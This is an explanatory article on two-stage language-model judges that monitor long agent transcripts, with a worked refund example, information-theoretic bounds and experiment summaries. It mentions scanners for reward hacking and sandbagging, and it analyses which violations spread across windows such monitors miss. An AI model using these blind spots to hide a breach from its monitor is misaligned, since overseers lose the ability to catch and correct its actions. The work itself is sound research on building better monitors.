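# Two-stage judging of long transcripts, with a final judge that reads only notes

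## How a two-stage judge works

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to assess a piece of work. The work may be a single answer, a conversation, or the record of an AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a search engine, a terminal or a payment system. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the basic case as ŷ = J(x, C). The judge J receives the work x and some context C, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a verdict ŷ, which may be a score, a preference or a critique. The judge can base its verdict only on x, C and what it already knows.

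A two-stage judge applies such models to a transcript too long to fit into one model call. The transcript is the full record of a conversation or an agent's run: messages, actions, tool calls and their results. A program splits it into contiguous windows (many papers call them chunks), each short enough for one call. In the first stage, a window judge reads each window in a separate call and writes a note on it. The note may contain findings, critiques, extracted facts, scores or a mixture of these. In the second stage, another call, the final judge, reads all the notes but not the transcript, and gives the verdict.

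The usual alternative is a single-pass judge, which reads the whole transcript in one call. *AJ-Bench* (2026) contains a typical prompt for one, with slots for the instruction the agent received and the whole run, a few guidelines on impartiality and looking for errors, and a required last line of TRUE or FALSE. Inspect Scout, a tool for searching transcripts, numbers every message and requires the judge to cite those numbers in its explanation. The worked example in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* is easy to judge because it has only two messages. A user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's WiFi, the assistant declines, and the judge cites message 2 and answers "yes" when asked whether the assistant refused.

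### Why one call may not be enough

The most obvious problem is that a long transcript can exceed the judge's context window, the maximum amount of text a model accepts at once, counted in tokens (pieces of words). *TRAIL* (2025), which tests whether models can find errors in agents' execution traces, compared the length of its traces with the limits of models available that spring, including GPT-4.1 and o3. The longest traces were about twice the limit, and for some models even the average trace exceeded it. The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) assesses every step of runs in which an agent operates a computer, and it receives each run in a single request. Several models, including Claude and Gemini, still returned errors in 2026 because of payload size, number of images or context window.

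Much of a long transcript is machine output that the agent received. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) lists long web pages, large blocks of structured data, error printouts and repeated tool responses, and warns that a run may still be too long after cleaning.

Cutting off whatever does not fit in a judge's context window may make its judgments less accurate. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that, across three benchmarks, judges were less accurate on prompts that had been truncated this way, and the drop was often large for models with short windows. The truncated prompts are also the longest ones, so part of that drop may come from harder cases. LiteTrajEval, the system in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation*, trims more selectively. It removes tool outputs that repeat earlier ones, gives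 each remaining step a share of a fixed budget, and truncates only if the total is still too long. A single judge can then read the result in one pass, but rules determine which parts to keep before the judge has read any of them.

A judge can also read a transcript poorly even when it fits in the context window. The evidence for this is mixed, and the effect depends a good deal on the judge and the question. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used a benchmark in which the judge sees a long context and picks the better of two responses to it. Kev-4B, a small decision model, chose correctly 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell by about 20 points at 8,000 tokens and was down to 44% at 64,000, though that figure rests on nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length. The benchmark did not test judging of agent runs.

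Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models on agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run, and the models then tried to find it. The best scores for naming the exact step were 26.8% on software-engineering runs, 32.3% on computer-use runs and 63.2% on science runs. The science runs average 10 steps and the others about 30, so length may explain the gap, but the subject matter differs too. Rahman and colleagues state that errors are also largest on the longest runs within each subject, but their preprint has a placeholder where the figure showing this should be.

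They also tested the easier question of whether a run contained any mistake. Length did not predict difficulty on this question. The computer-use runs are as long as the software-engineering ones, yet the best F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms) was about 88% on computer use and 70% on software engineering. So a strong model that only has to answer pass or fail may not need any help with a transcript that fits in its context window.

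Short windows can also reduce cost and keep the judge focused. *TRIAGE* (2026) uses a judge to label what each segment of a run contributed, as a signal for training agents. The judge sees only a limited stretch of the run around each segment, because repeated calls on whole runs are expensive and long inputs made the labels less focused on that segment.

A single-pass judge can do very well on short runs, where none of this applies. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk in which a program inserts a one-step fault into a correct run, so every label is exact. A 14-billion-parameter model told to check each step caught every fault of four types that leave the agent's final reply unchanged, and it raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

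### Cut, write notes, compress, decide

A two-stage judge first cuts the transcript into windows. If a cut separates an action from its result, neither window judge sees both. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) describes STITCH, a system that selects training data from the runs of coding agents and tries to avoid such cuts. STITCH ends each window at the first safe point past a minimum length, such as just after a tool result or at a new instruction from the user, and avoids cutting while a tool call is pending. If it finds no safe point before the maximum length, it cuts there anyway. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, Inspect Scout fits each window within 80% of the model's available context.

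Then the window judges write their notes. Each receives its own window and the task, which covers the question, the rules and any instructions on what to write down. To make the notes comparable, a designer can add a note format, a fixed list of fields that every window judge must fill in. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses four fields, one of them a confidence score out of 5. No window judge sees another's window or note, so they can all run at the same time.

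A very long transcript can produce more notes than the final judge has room for. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a model then takes the notes in groups that fit, writes one compact note per group in the same format, and repeats this until the total is short enough. The final judge then reads these condensed notes instead of the original ones. This step never runs for transcripts of moderate length.

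Last, the final judge decides. For a transcript of k windows the whole procedure, leaving out the optional compression, is:

```
n_i     = f(window i, task)          for i = 1, ..., k
verdict = g(n_1, ..., n_k, task)
```

Here n_i is the note on window i, f is the window judge and g is the final judge. The two judges can be the same model with different prompts, as in LLM×MapReduce.

In the first line, the note on window 3 depends only on that window of the transcript. Completely rewriting window 2 would not change the note on window 3, apart from randomness in the model's output. The transcript does not appear in the second line. In the notation of You and colleagues, the notes replace x. The final judge therefore has no evidence beyond what the notes include, and for some facts, neither judge's skill can make up for an omission.

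The facts most at risk are cross-window facts, which a judge can establish only by combining material from two or more windows. Zhou and colleagues call this problem inter-chunk dependency. They distinguish it from inter-chunk conflict, where different pieces of the text supply contradictory evidence. Their tasks are mostly question answering and retrieval over long documents.

Several related designs also split or summarise the transcript, and people sometimes describe them in the same terms as two-stage judging. In one, ordinary code takes the mean, maximum or majority vote of the window scores, and no model reads the notes. In another, the judge reads the transcript in order, seeing each new part alongside a summary of what came before, as the judge panel does in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026). In a third, the judge can go back to any passage in the transcript before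 it decides, which makes it one of the evidence-seeking judges that You and colleagues survey.

Working software mixes these approaches. In Inspect Scout, the same window answers can go either to a formula (for example, "yes" overall if any window gave a "yes") or to a language model that receives each window's answer and explanation. STITCH mixes them differently. It gives each window judge a short memory of the preceding windows, so its f has a third input, but its final judge still works only from segment summaries and their scores from 1 to 10.

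### From book summaries to agent runs

The design is older than its use on agents. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. Those models could take only 2,048 tokens at a time, a few pages, so a fixed algorithm cut the book into pieces. The model summarised each piece and then summarised the summaries, to a depth of three for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

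The larger aim of Wu and colleagues was to learn how people can supervise a model on work that takes too long to check. Collecting each data point from someone who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much. During training, people therefore wrote and compared higher-level summaries using lower-level ones, without having read the book, much as a final judge works only from notes. The method's characteristic weakness is that a passage from late in a book may make little sense by itself. Wu and colleagues supplied earlier summaries along with each passage, but the finished summaries still often left out important details or missed the broader context. They matched the quality of human-written summaries for about 5% of books.

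Zhou and colleagues credit LangChain, an early library for building software on language models, with introducing the map-reduce version in 2022. A model processes the pieces in parallel (map), and a further step combines the results (reduce). LLM×MapReduce followed in 2024 and let a model with an effective context of 8,000 tokens work on texts that averaged over 100,000 tokens.

Two-stage judging spread to agents later and gradually. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes Behavior Judge, which picks the best of several attempts at a computer task. One model writes down facts about the attempts, and another uses those facts to choose. The best configuration used Opus 4.5 to write the facts and GPT-5 to choose among ten attempts. Behavior Judge only compares runs and does not give a verdict on a single run. Inspect Scout gained automatic segmentation, and the option to have a language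 model combine the answers from each window, on 16 March 2026, according to the release notes from Meridian Labs (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has built Inspect Scout into its infrastructure. The example configuration in METR's *Running Scout Scans* includes scanners for reward hacking (scoring well by gaming the test) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Whether a particular scan has a final judge depends on how its author chooses to combine the answers. Anthropic has built a monitoring system with a similar design.

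STITCH, from April 2026, comes close to the full design as applied to agent runs, but the evidence for it is indirect. The CodeArts Model Team trained coding models on data that STITCH selected and measured how well they coded. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 43.4% of a standard set of software-repair tasks after this training, compared with 34.4% after training on data from ordinary rejection sampling and 26.6% without either kind of training. A statistical filter had discarded many runs before any window judge read them, so the gain reflects the combined effect of the filter and the judges. It also does not measure how often the final judge was right about a run.

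### An example: three refunds in four windows

Suppose a customer-support agent works under two rules. It must check the order before paying a refund, and it needs a manager's approval to refund one customer more than $500 in total. A long conversation with one customer about one order fills four windows. In window 2, the agent checks the order and then refunds $200. It refunds another $180 in window 3 and $150 in window 4, all without a manager's approval. The agent has kept the first rule, but its refunds total $530, which breaks the second.

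Every window judge receives both rules as part of its task. The notes might come out like this:

| Window | What happens | Note | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer complains and asks for money back | "No refund issued. No violation." | 5 out of 5 |
| 2 | The agent checks the order and refunds $200 | "Checked the order, then issued a refund within the $500 limit. No violation." | 4 out of 5 |
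| 3 | The agent refunds $180 | "Issued a refund within the $500 limit. Refunded without checking the order." | 5 out of 5 |
| 4 | The agent refunds $150 | "Issued a refund within the $500 limit. No violation." | 5 out of 5 |

Each window judge correctly compared the one refund in its window with the $500 limit. The breach shows up only when refunds from different windows are considered together, and none of the notes include it.

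The judge of window 3 also made a mistake. It reported with the highest available confidence that the agent had not checked, when it could tell only that no check appears in window 3. The judge of window 4 could not see the check either, but happened not to comment on its absence. Without a note format, nothing requires the judges to cover the same points.

The final judge reads the four notes. It finds "within the $500 limit" three times but has no amounts to add up. It also has conflicting notes on the check, meaning notes whose claims about the same matter cannot all be true. The order was the same throughout, and the agent either checked it before refunding or did not. But the final judge can't be sure the notes conflict, because window 3 might have concerned a second order that the agent never looked at. If it goes by stated confidence, it will believe note 3 over note 2. These notes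 could lead it to a verdict like "Violation: the agent paid a refund without checking the order. It stayed within the refund limit," although both claims are false.

Calibration is the agreement between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right. The window judge is overconfident if its notes are right less often than their stated confidence implies. One wrong note with a confidence of 5 out of 5 is not enough to establish this, since one would have to collect many notes with that score and count how many are correct. The final judge sees the score but does not have that count.

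Each error here has a fairly simple remedy. If the note format had included a field for amounts, the final judge could have added 200, 180 and 150. If the judge of window 3 had written "no check in this window", its note would not have contradicted note 2. But whoever designs the note format has to think of including amounts before seeing the transcript, and a long transcript contains many things that might turn out to matter. A single-pass judge would have had the check and all three amounts in its input, though it might not have added the amounts.

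## Theory: what cannot reach the final judge

The final judge sees only the task and the notes, so it can't distinguish two transcripts of the same task that produce the same notes. It will either flag both or pass both. If its output varies from call to call, it will flag both with the same probability. A more capable final judge can't distinguish them either, because its input would be the same for both.

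In the refund example, suppose the last refund is $110 instead of $150. The three refunds now total $490 rather than $530, so the agent stays under the $500 it may pay without approval. If the note on window 4 reads "Issued a refund within the $500 limit" in both versions, the final judge gets the same four notes for a clean run and for a violation.

### A ceiling on what any final judge can do

Real notes vary more than this. A window judge might mention the amount on one call and leave it out on the next, so the two transcripts produce overlapping distributions of notes, P1 for violations and P0 for clean runs. A yes-or-no test on a set of notes, such as "does any note mention $150?", comes out "yes" with some probability under P1 and some probability under P0. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between those two probabilities that any such test achieves. It is 0 if the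 distributions are the same and 1 if no set of notes could come from both.

The final judge's decision to flag is one of these tests, which is nearly the whole proof. Let A be all the sets of notes that the judge flags. Then:

```
flag rate on violations − flag rate on clean runs = P1(A) − P0(A) ≤ TV(P1, P0)
```

The inequality holds because TV is the maximum over all such sets, including A. A randomized judge is equivalent to one that picks a fixed rule at random and follows it. Every fixed rule satisfies the bound, so their average does too. A judge could reach the bound by flagging exactly the notes that are more probable under P1 than under P0, but it would have to know both distributions.

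Suppose the judge of window 4 records the amount in 60% of its notes and otherwise writes only "within limit", and the other notes are the same in both versions. TV is then 0.6. If the final judge flags only when it reads "$150", it catches 60% of the violations and raises no false alarms. If it also flags whenever the amount is missing, it catches every violation but flags 40% of clean runs. Either way, the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 60 points, and no prompt for the final judge can widen this gap. Compressing the notes first can shrink the gap but not widen it.

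*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) applies the same classical inequality to monitors that read one whole transcript. A monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations it flags and the share of clean runs it passes, cannot exceed ½ + ½ TV. In Xu's test, an assistant states a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must decide whether it belongs to the user or leaked from another customer's records. A coin flip determines which of two equally plausible values is the user's own, so leaks and clean runs look the same and TV is zero.

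Xu put the detail into synthetic agent runs of 2 to 64 turns, and average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. On 16-turn runs, monitors told to imagine a second run for comparison scored 50.4%. These results follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the transcripts contained no accidental clue. An earlier version did contain one, since the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, yet two frontier models had certified the whole set as sound. Notes could contain such clues too. A window judge that sees $150 might word its notes slightly differently from one that sees $110, which would raise TV above zero without giving the final judge anything it should rely on.

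### Why the whole transcript is not always better

The bound is closely related to the data processing inequality in information theory. The 2026 preprint *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* uses this inequality to compare a model that reads the full context C with one that reads only messages M made from C. The messages cannot contain more information about the correct answer than C does, because anyone with the full context could write the messages themselves and then apply whatever rule the second model uses.

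This holds for an ideal reader. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for the argument to work in practice. Both designs must have the same total budget of reasoning tokens, and the single model must not get worse as its context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) also objects that this kind of theory assumes a central reader with unlimited capacity.

Real readers can violate the second condition. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), small models summarised long documents and larger models answered questions from the summaries. On synthetic patient records, GPT-4o was about 4 percentage points more accurate with summaries from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters than when it read the records itself. The task was question answering rather than judging, but the result shows that the inequality does not determine which kind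 of judge a designer should build.

### Correct scores can still be useless

Information can be lost even when every window judge is right. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a customer who orders a cable with one of two connector types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If the ordered and delivered types are independent and each connector is equally likely, each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50%, whatever it observed. Someone who reads only those two probabilities can't tell whether the cable matches the order, but could tell from the two connector types.

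In a transcript split into windows, the order might be in window 1 and the delivery in window 4. If the notes gave only the likelihood of a violation, from 0 to 100, they would lose all information about whether the two match. Chu and Shen measure the loss as the extra prediction error that remains when the reports are exact and an ideal reader combines them. In the connector example the loss is one full bit, which is all the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. They tested this on 60 order-and-product pairs with several attributes. Combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

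Scores can be enough when each agent has separate evidence about the same thing. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each read a noisy sensor on one machine. Given the machine's true state, the readings are independent, and a formula that avoids double-counting the shared information recovered the exact joint probability in all 32 patterns. Scores might also be enough for judging whether an agent was rude, because each window offers its own evidence. This doesn't apply to cross-window facts, because the evidence in one window can't be interpreted without the evidence in the other.

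### Which cross-window facts a note format can rescue

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something from their combined inputs. Its simultaneous-message model closely matches the two-stage judge. In this model, as *Shared Randomness and Quantum Communication in the Multi-Party Model* (2012) defines it, k players each send one message to a referee, who works out the answer from those messages. The players cannot talk to each other, and the referee cannot reply. *Simultaneous Multiparty Communication Complexity of Composed Functions* (2017) notes that, because of these restrictions, the players never need fewer bits than they would if they could converse.

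The window judges are the players, the notes are their messages, and the final judge is the referee. The players can agree in advance on what to send, and a note format is one such agreement. The model also gives everyone unlimited computing power, so if establishing a fact takes long messages even then, better window judges will not make them shorter.

Totals and counts are the easiest information to preserve. They need a field for amounts, which the refund notes lacked. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that divides data among several agents, places sums and maxima in the easiest of its three levels. Counting different things takes more care. If each of four notes records "contacted two customers", the number of different customers could be anything from two to eight. The notes have to name the customers, and that list grows with the transcript.

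The final judge needs a report from every window to establish that something, such as a manager's approval, never happened. A required field ("manager's approval in this window: yes or no") provides these reports, but only if the designer thought of the event beforehand. If the field is optional, a note that doesn't mention approval could mean that there was none or that the window judge didn't look. Errors also accumulate across windows. If each of 20 window judges has an independent 2% chance of reporting an approval that isn't there, the chance of at least one false report is about 33%.

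The order of the windows preserves some of the order of events, and message numbers give the order within each window. To track a changing state, the notes should record how each window changed it, rather than what it was. Suppose the question is whether an alarm was on at the end of the run, and in window 3 the agent only flips the switch. The judge of window 3 cannot tell whether the alarm is now on, but it can write "flipped once", and the final judge can combine that with the other notes. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) proves that a method of this kind works for any fixed, finite set of operations, with total communication proportional to the number of agents. Causes are harder to track, because finding one may require following a chain of references through several windows.

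The final judge can easily tell whether two mentions refer to the same object if both windows contain an identifier and the format requires window judges to copy it exactly. *Non-locality and Communication Complexity* (2009) reports a lower bound of about √n bits for checking whether two n-bit strings are equal in the simultaneous-message model. This bound matters little for an eight-digit order number, which a window judge can copy. For something long, like two versions of a file, ordinary code could add a short fingerprint of each version to the notes. But no format helps if the customer says "refund that one as well" and the thing they mean is in an earlier window, because the window judge never saw its identifier.

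The notes may record a promise but omit its later breach. Suppose the agent promises in window 1 not to contact the customer's employer, then emails the employer in window 5. The window 1 notes can record the promise in a field for commitments, since there are usually few of them. But the window 5 judge hasn't read the promise, so it may leave out the email as one routine message among forty.

Computer scientists study the general version as set disjointness: one party has a set of forbidden things, another has a set of things that happened, and they must determine whether the sets overlap. *Are We Still Missing an Item?* (2024) cites the standard theorem that any randomised protocol needs communication proportional to n, the number of possible items, even if the parties can talk back and forth. That is a worst case with large sets on both sides. With only one promise, a short exchange would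 be enough if the final judge could ask the judge that read window 5 about the employer, but it can't, because the notes are written in a single round.

### Details whose importance appears later

The single promise is an example of a more general problem. A detail can look trivial in its own window but matter because of something in another. For example, an early tool result may list hundreds of account settings, and a much later message may reveal that one of them should have been off. For the final judge to notice the error, the window judge would have had to know which setting to record.

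The corresponding problem in communication complexity is called INDEX. Alice has a string of n bits, Bob has a position i, and Bob has to output the bit at that position. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) prove that if only Alice can send a message, its length must be proportional to n. If Bob can speak first, he sends i, which takes about log₂ n bits, and Alice replies with one bit. If the string records 1,000 details, one bit each, this exchange takes about 11 bits in total.

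When the string fully determines the message, part of the argument is counting. There are more n-bit strings than messages of any fixed shorter length, so two different strings must produce the same message. They differ in at least one position, and Bob will be wrong about one of them if he is asked about that position. The full proof also covers randomised messages. It shows that a message well below n bits leaves Bob wrong a substantial fraction of the time even on randomly chosen strings and positions, so the result does not depend on a few contrived inputs. But random bits have no patterns that a shorter message could exploit, and real tool output often has them.

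Chu and Shen tested language models on this problem. One agent knew an error code, and another had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, one per code. With 64 tokens for messages, sending as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the manual holder received the code first, both Qwen models they tested got all 100 right. If everyone knew the code from the start, both methods got every answer right. So the difficulty came from not knowing what to look up. A two-stage judge avoids this difficulty for anything the designer names in the task.

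A more compact format removed the gap. Chu and Shen encoded the entire table as a short string of hexadecimal digits that fit within the 64 tokens, and the reader answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. With 1,024 entries, the string needed a budget of 256 tokens. The reader then got 22 out of 25 cases right, and all 25 when given more room to reason. This works because the details form a table of yes-or-no values. Nobody has an equally compact encoding for everything that might matter in an agent's run, and a note that tries to list it all will grow toward the length of the window.

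### One round of notes against several

With a single round, the notes must be longer when the final judge has to follow a chain of references. Suppose an agent may not send internal documents to contractors. In window 6 it sends one "to the owner of ticket 88". A table in window 2 shows that ticket 88 belongs to user 412, and a staff directory in window 4 lists user 412 as a contractor. A judge that could ask follow-up questions would need only two short ones, one about the ticket and one about the user. With only one round, the note on window 2 would have to list every ticket owner, and the note on window 4 would have to give the status of every member of staff.

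The formal version is pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each have a list of n pointers, and every entry refers to a position in the other person's list. Starting from Alice's first entry, they must find where they end up after k steps. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) explains that Alice and Bob can take turns announcing the next position, which takes k rounds and about k log₂ n bits. For two steps and 1,000 pointers each, that is about 20 bits.

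Papadimitriou and Sipser, who introduced the problem, showed that for two steps any one-round protocol needs communication proportional to n, exponentially more than the log n of the two-round protocol. Restricting both parties to simultaneous messages to a referee cannot reduce the communication below what one round needs.

Longer chains also require much more communication when the parties have one round too few. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, prove that k−1 rounds require at least on the order of n/k + k bits, even when the pointers are random. A known method comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound. Both parties start by sending a random sample of their pointers, hoping that one will let them skip a step. Adding a few extra details to a note is a similar gamble that one of them will be useful to the final judge.

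Fischer and colleagues prove that the parties need on the order of k log(n/k) bits no matter how many rounds they have, so being one round short makes little difference for very long chains, where k is greater than about √n. An extra round saves the most bits when a short chain runs through long lists, as in the ticket example.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues apply these ideas to language models. In their theory, each agent gets an equal part of the input and one of them acts as manager. Looking up a single fact takes a constant amount of communication however many agents there are, because all of them know the question. Following a chain of k facts takes about k exchanges, and adding agents doesn't reduce this in the worst case. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mention LLM×MapReduce among designs that move the context bottleneck to the manager, which then has to combine many responses.

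Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tried their methods on Llama models with questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" Asking for one link at a time generally beat a majority vote, and the advantage grew with the number of links. With four links, the vote sometimes won. They suggest that each extra round brings another chance to fail. None of these experiments involved judging a transcript.

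Extra rounds help only if the models use them properly. In one of Chu and Shen's checks, Gemma, a smaller model, failed to send the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, which eliminated the benefit of asking first. Liu and colleagues let groups of 2 to 100 agents communicate over many rounds. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models they tried, succeeded 62% of the time on tasks like sums and maxima but only 12% on tasks like sorting, where any agent may need data from any other. However, every agent had to produce the complete answer, which is harder than having one final judge produce it.

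### How omissions add up

Even with the right note format, a window judge will also sometimes leave a field empty. Suppose it records each of the three refunds with probability 0.9, independently. The final judge then receives all three amounts in about 73% of runs (0.9³). In the other 27%, at least one is missing. Omitting any one brings the visible total below $500, so the final judge misses the violation even though it adds correctly. For all three amounts to arrive 95% of the time, the window judge would have to record each one about 98.3% of the time.

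The argument does not require omissions to be independent. If the judge records each of three amounts 90% of the time, the chance of getting all three is between 70% and 90%, depending on whether the omissions fall in different runs or the same ones. With ten amounts, the range is 0% to 90%, and the chance is about 35% if omissions are independent. An omission also matters less when the total is well over the limit. If one of three $300 refunds were missing from the notes, the other two would still total $600 and break the $500 rule.

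The format can at least make an omission visible. If the note includes "one refund, amount not recorded", the final judge still cannot recover the amount, but it can identify $380 as an incomplete total and decline to give a verdict.

The 0.9 is an invented number. The theorems don't determine the real one, because they establish what is possible for a given distribution of notes, not how often a window judge leaves something out. The communication bounds also mostly apply to the worst inputs of a given size, while many transcripts repeat important facts several times.

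He et al. come closer to measuring real omissions. They sorted the errors made by their summarising models and found that the summary gave a wrong answer in 36.3% of them, gave no answer in 33.3%, and left out some of the necessary information in 30.4%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how likely a summary is to lose a fact. The summarising models also knew the question beforehand, unlike window judges looking for an unexpected violation.

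He and colleagues found that improving the summariser mattered more than improving the model that read the summaries. On the patient records, going from a 1-billion to a 7-billion-parameter summariser raised accuracy by 60%, while going from a 70-billion to a 405-billion-parameter reader raised it by only 12%. This is consistent with the first stage limiting the second, although the smallest summarisers had far more room to improve.

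Testing a complete two-stage judge gives only indirect evidence about its notes. If the judge flags 70% of violations and 10% of clean runs, TV must be at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. If the two rates differ by only 5 points, the notes may be nearly useless, or the final judge may be bad at reading them. To tell which, one has to count how many of the facts known to be in the transcript appear in the notes.

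## Experiments comparing split reading with reading the whole

Cutting a text into windows gives each model call less to read, so it is less likely to overlook something, but facts that span windows can get lost. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied which effect is larger by giving models the same long inputs whole and in pieces. In the split version, "workers" each read one window and a "manager" answers from their notes, as in a two-stage judge. However, the tasks include retrieval, question answering and summarising, and none asks for a verdict on a transcript.

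### Where a split reading loses points

Xu and colleagues divide the system's score by the score of a perfect answer and write the result as a product of three factors:

```
S(h(â)) / S(y*)  =  S(h*(a*)) / S(y*)         task factor
                  × S(h(a*))  / S(h*(a*))     aggregator factor
                  × S(h(â))   / S(h(a*))      model factor
```

S is the score, and y* is the correct answer. The notes are a* if they are the best the format permits and â if they are the ones the workers wrote. The actual manager is h, and the best possible one is h*. The task factor falls below 1 when even perfect notes in this format leave out something the answer needs. The aggregator factor measures the loss when the actual manager reads perfect notes, and the model factor measures the further loss from the workers' mistakes.

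If the factors are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, the system keeps their product, about 68% of the score. Taking the negative natural logarithm of each factor turns the product into a sum, so the losses of 0.11, 0.05 and 0.22 add up to 0.38.

The equation holds for any such system because the middle terms cancel, so it predicts nothing by itself. Nobody can observe a* or h* directly, so Xu and colleagues inferred which factor mattered most from how the scores changed with window size.

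### Does splitting always win in the end?

They also argue that a split system must beat a single reader, even a stronger one, once the input is long enough. They assume that the single reader's log-loss per token rises without limit as the input grows. They also assume that the split system uses windows of fixed size and that each window adds at most a fixed amount of loss, including any loss from combining the notes. The split system's total loss then grows at most in proportion to length, so the single reader's total loss eventually exceeds it.

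The conclusion depends on the single reader's loss growing faster than the length of the input. If both designs' losses are proportional to length, the design that loses less per token does better at every length. If the single reader's loss levels off while the split system keeps losing a little in each window, reading the whole does better on long inputs.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the single reader's loss can't keep growing. A judge that flips a coin has a loss of about 0.69, and only a judge that is wrong more often than chance does worse. So the theorem can't show which design is better for pass-or-fail judging, and a designer has to compare the two at the transcript lengths that occur in practice.

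The manager's input grows with the number of notes, so if models make more errors on long inputs, the manager will too once there are enough notes. Xu and colleagues allow for merging the notes in stages, but they assume that the error from merging stays bounded.

The measurements support the growth assumption in some cases. When Llama 70B had to look up one value in a long list of key-value pairs, its accuracy was 100% up to 32,000 tokens, 91% at 64,000 and 15% at 128,000. Its log-loss grew about 20-fold between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o, OpenAI's stronger model at the time, made no errors on this task at any length. When GPT-4o had to find, for example, the second smallest number in a long list, its accuracy fell from 54% at 64,000 tokens to 33% at 128,000. Its total log-loss less than doubled, but the increase over its log-loss at 1,000 tokens more than tripled.

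### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues used five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-72B. They cut inputs of 128,000 tokens into equal windows of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens without overlap. The workers and the manager were always the same model. These are the scores for two of the models, with the range over all seven window sizes in the "split" columns:

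| Task (measure) | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval (accuracy) | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Number finding (accuracy) | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions (F1) | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Four-choice questions (accuracy) | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summarising (ROUGE, overlap with a reference summary) | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
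| Masked character (accuracy) | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

With the best window size, splitting helped on every task except the last, and it helped most on retrieval and number finding. On number finding, GPT-4o mini (0.55), Llama 70B (0.57) and Qwen (0.46) all scored higher reading the list in pieces than GPT-4o did reading it whole (0.33).

The other gains depend more on choosing the right window size. On open questions, Llama did better than when reading the whole at only one of the seven sizes, 16,000 tokens. It tied at 8,000 and did worse at the other five. GPT-4o mini gained at most 0.02 in summarising, and four of the seven sizes lowered its score. The tables have no error bars, so differences this small are weak evidence.

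Number finding suits splitting unusually well because the answer depends only on the few windows that contain the smallest numbers. A worker that misreads any other window does no harm unless it reports a number that is too small. By contrast, a two-stage judge that has to establish that something never happened relies on workers reading every window correctly.

In the masked-character task, the model reads a long script in which one character's name is hidden and identifies that character, largely from how the characters talk to each other. Llama's score rose with window size, from only 0.04 at 1,000 tokens to 0.17 at 64,000, about the same as with the whole script. Xu and colleagues conclude that the clues depend on each other across windows, and that the manager can't recover these connections from the notes. But neither model did well with the whole script either, so the results show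 how much small windows can lose but give little evidence of how well a good single reader would do.

### What the workers should write down

A long input needs different instructions once it is split. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number, and two windows contain 3, 9, 12 and 5, 7, 20, so the answer is 5. If each worker gets the original question, the workers report 9 and 7, and the manager never receives the 5. If each worker reports its two smallest numbers, the manager gets 3, 9, 5 and 7 and can find the answer. This always works because only one number in the whole list is smaller than the answer, so the answer must be among the two smallest in its window.

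Xu and colleagues had a Qwen model, the "planner", rewrite the workers' and manager's instructions in this way. The planner then revised them once, based on the validation examples the system got wrong. On number finding and four-choice questions, the planner's instructions worked better than simple ones that told each worker to solve the task on its own window.

By their own definitions, much of this gain belongs to the task factor, at least for number finding, though they count it as better aggregation. Even the best possible manager could not find 5 in notes that contain only 9 and 7. In a two-stage judge, a poor verdict may therefore call for different instructions to the window judges, even when the final judge appears to be at fault.

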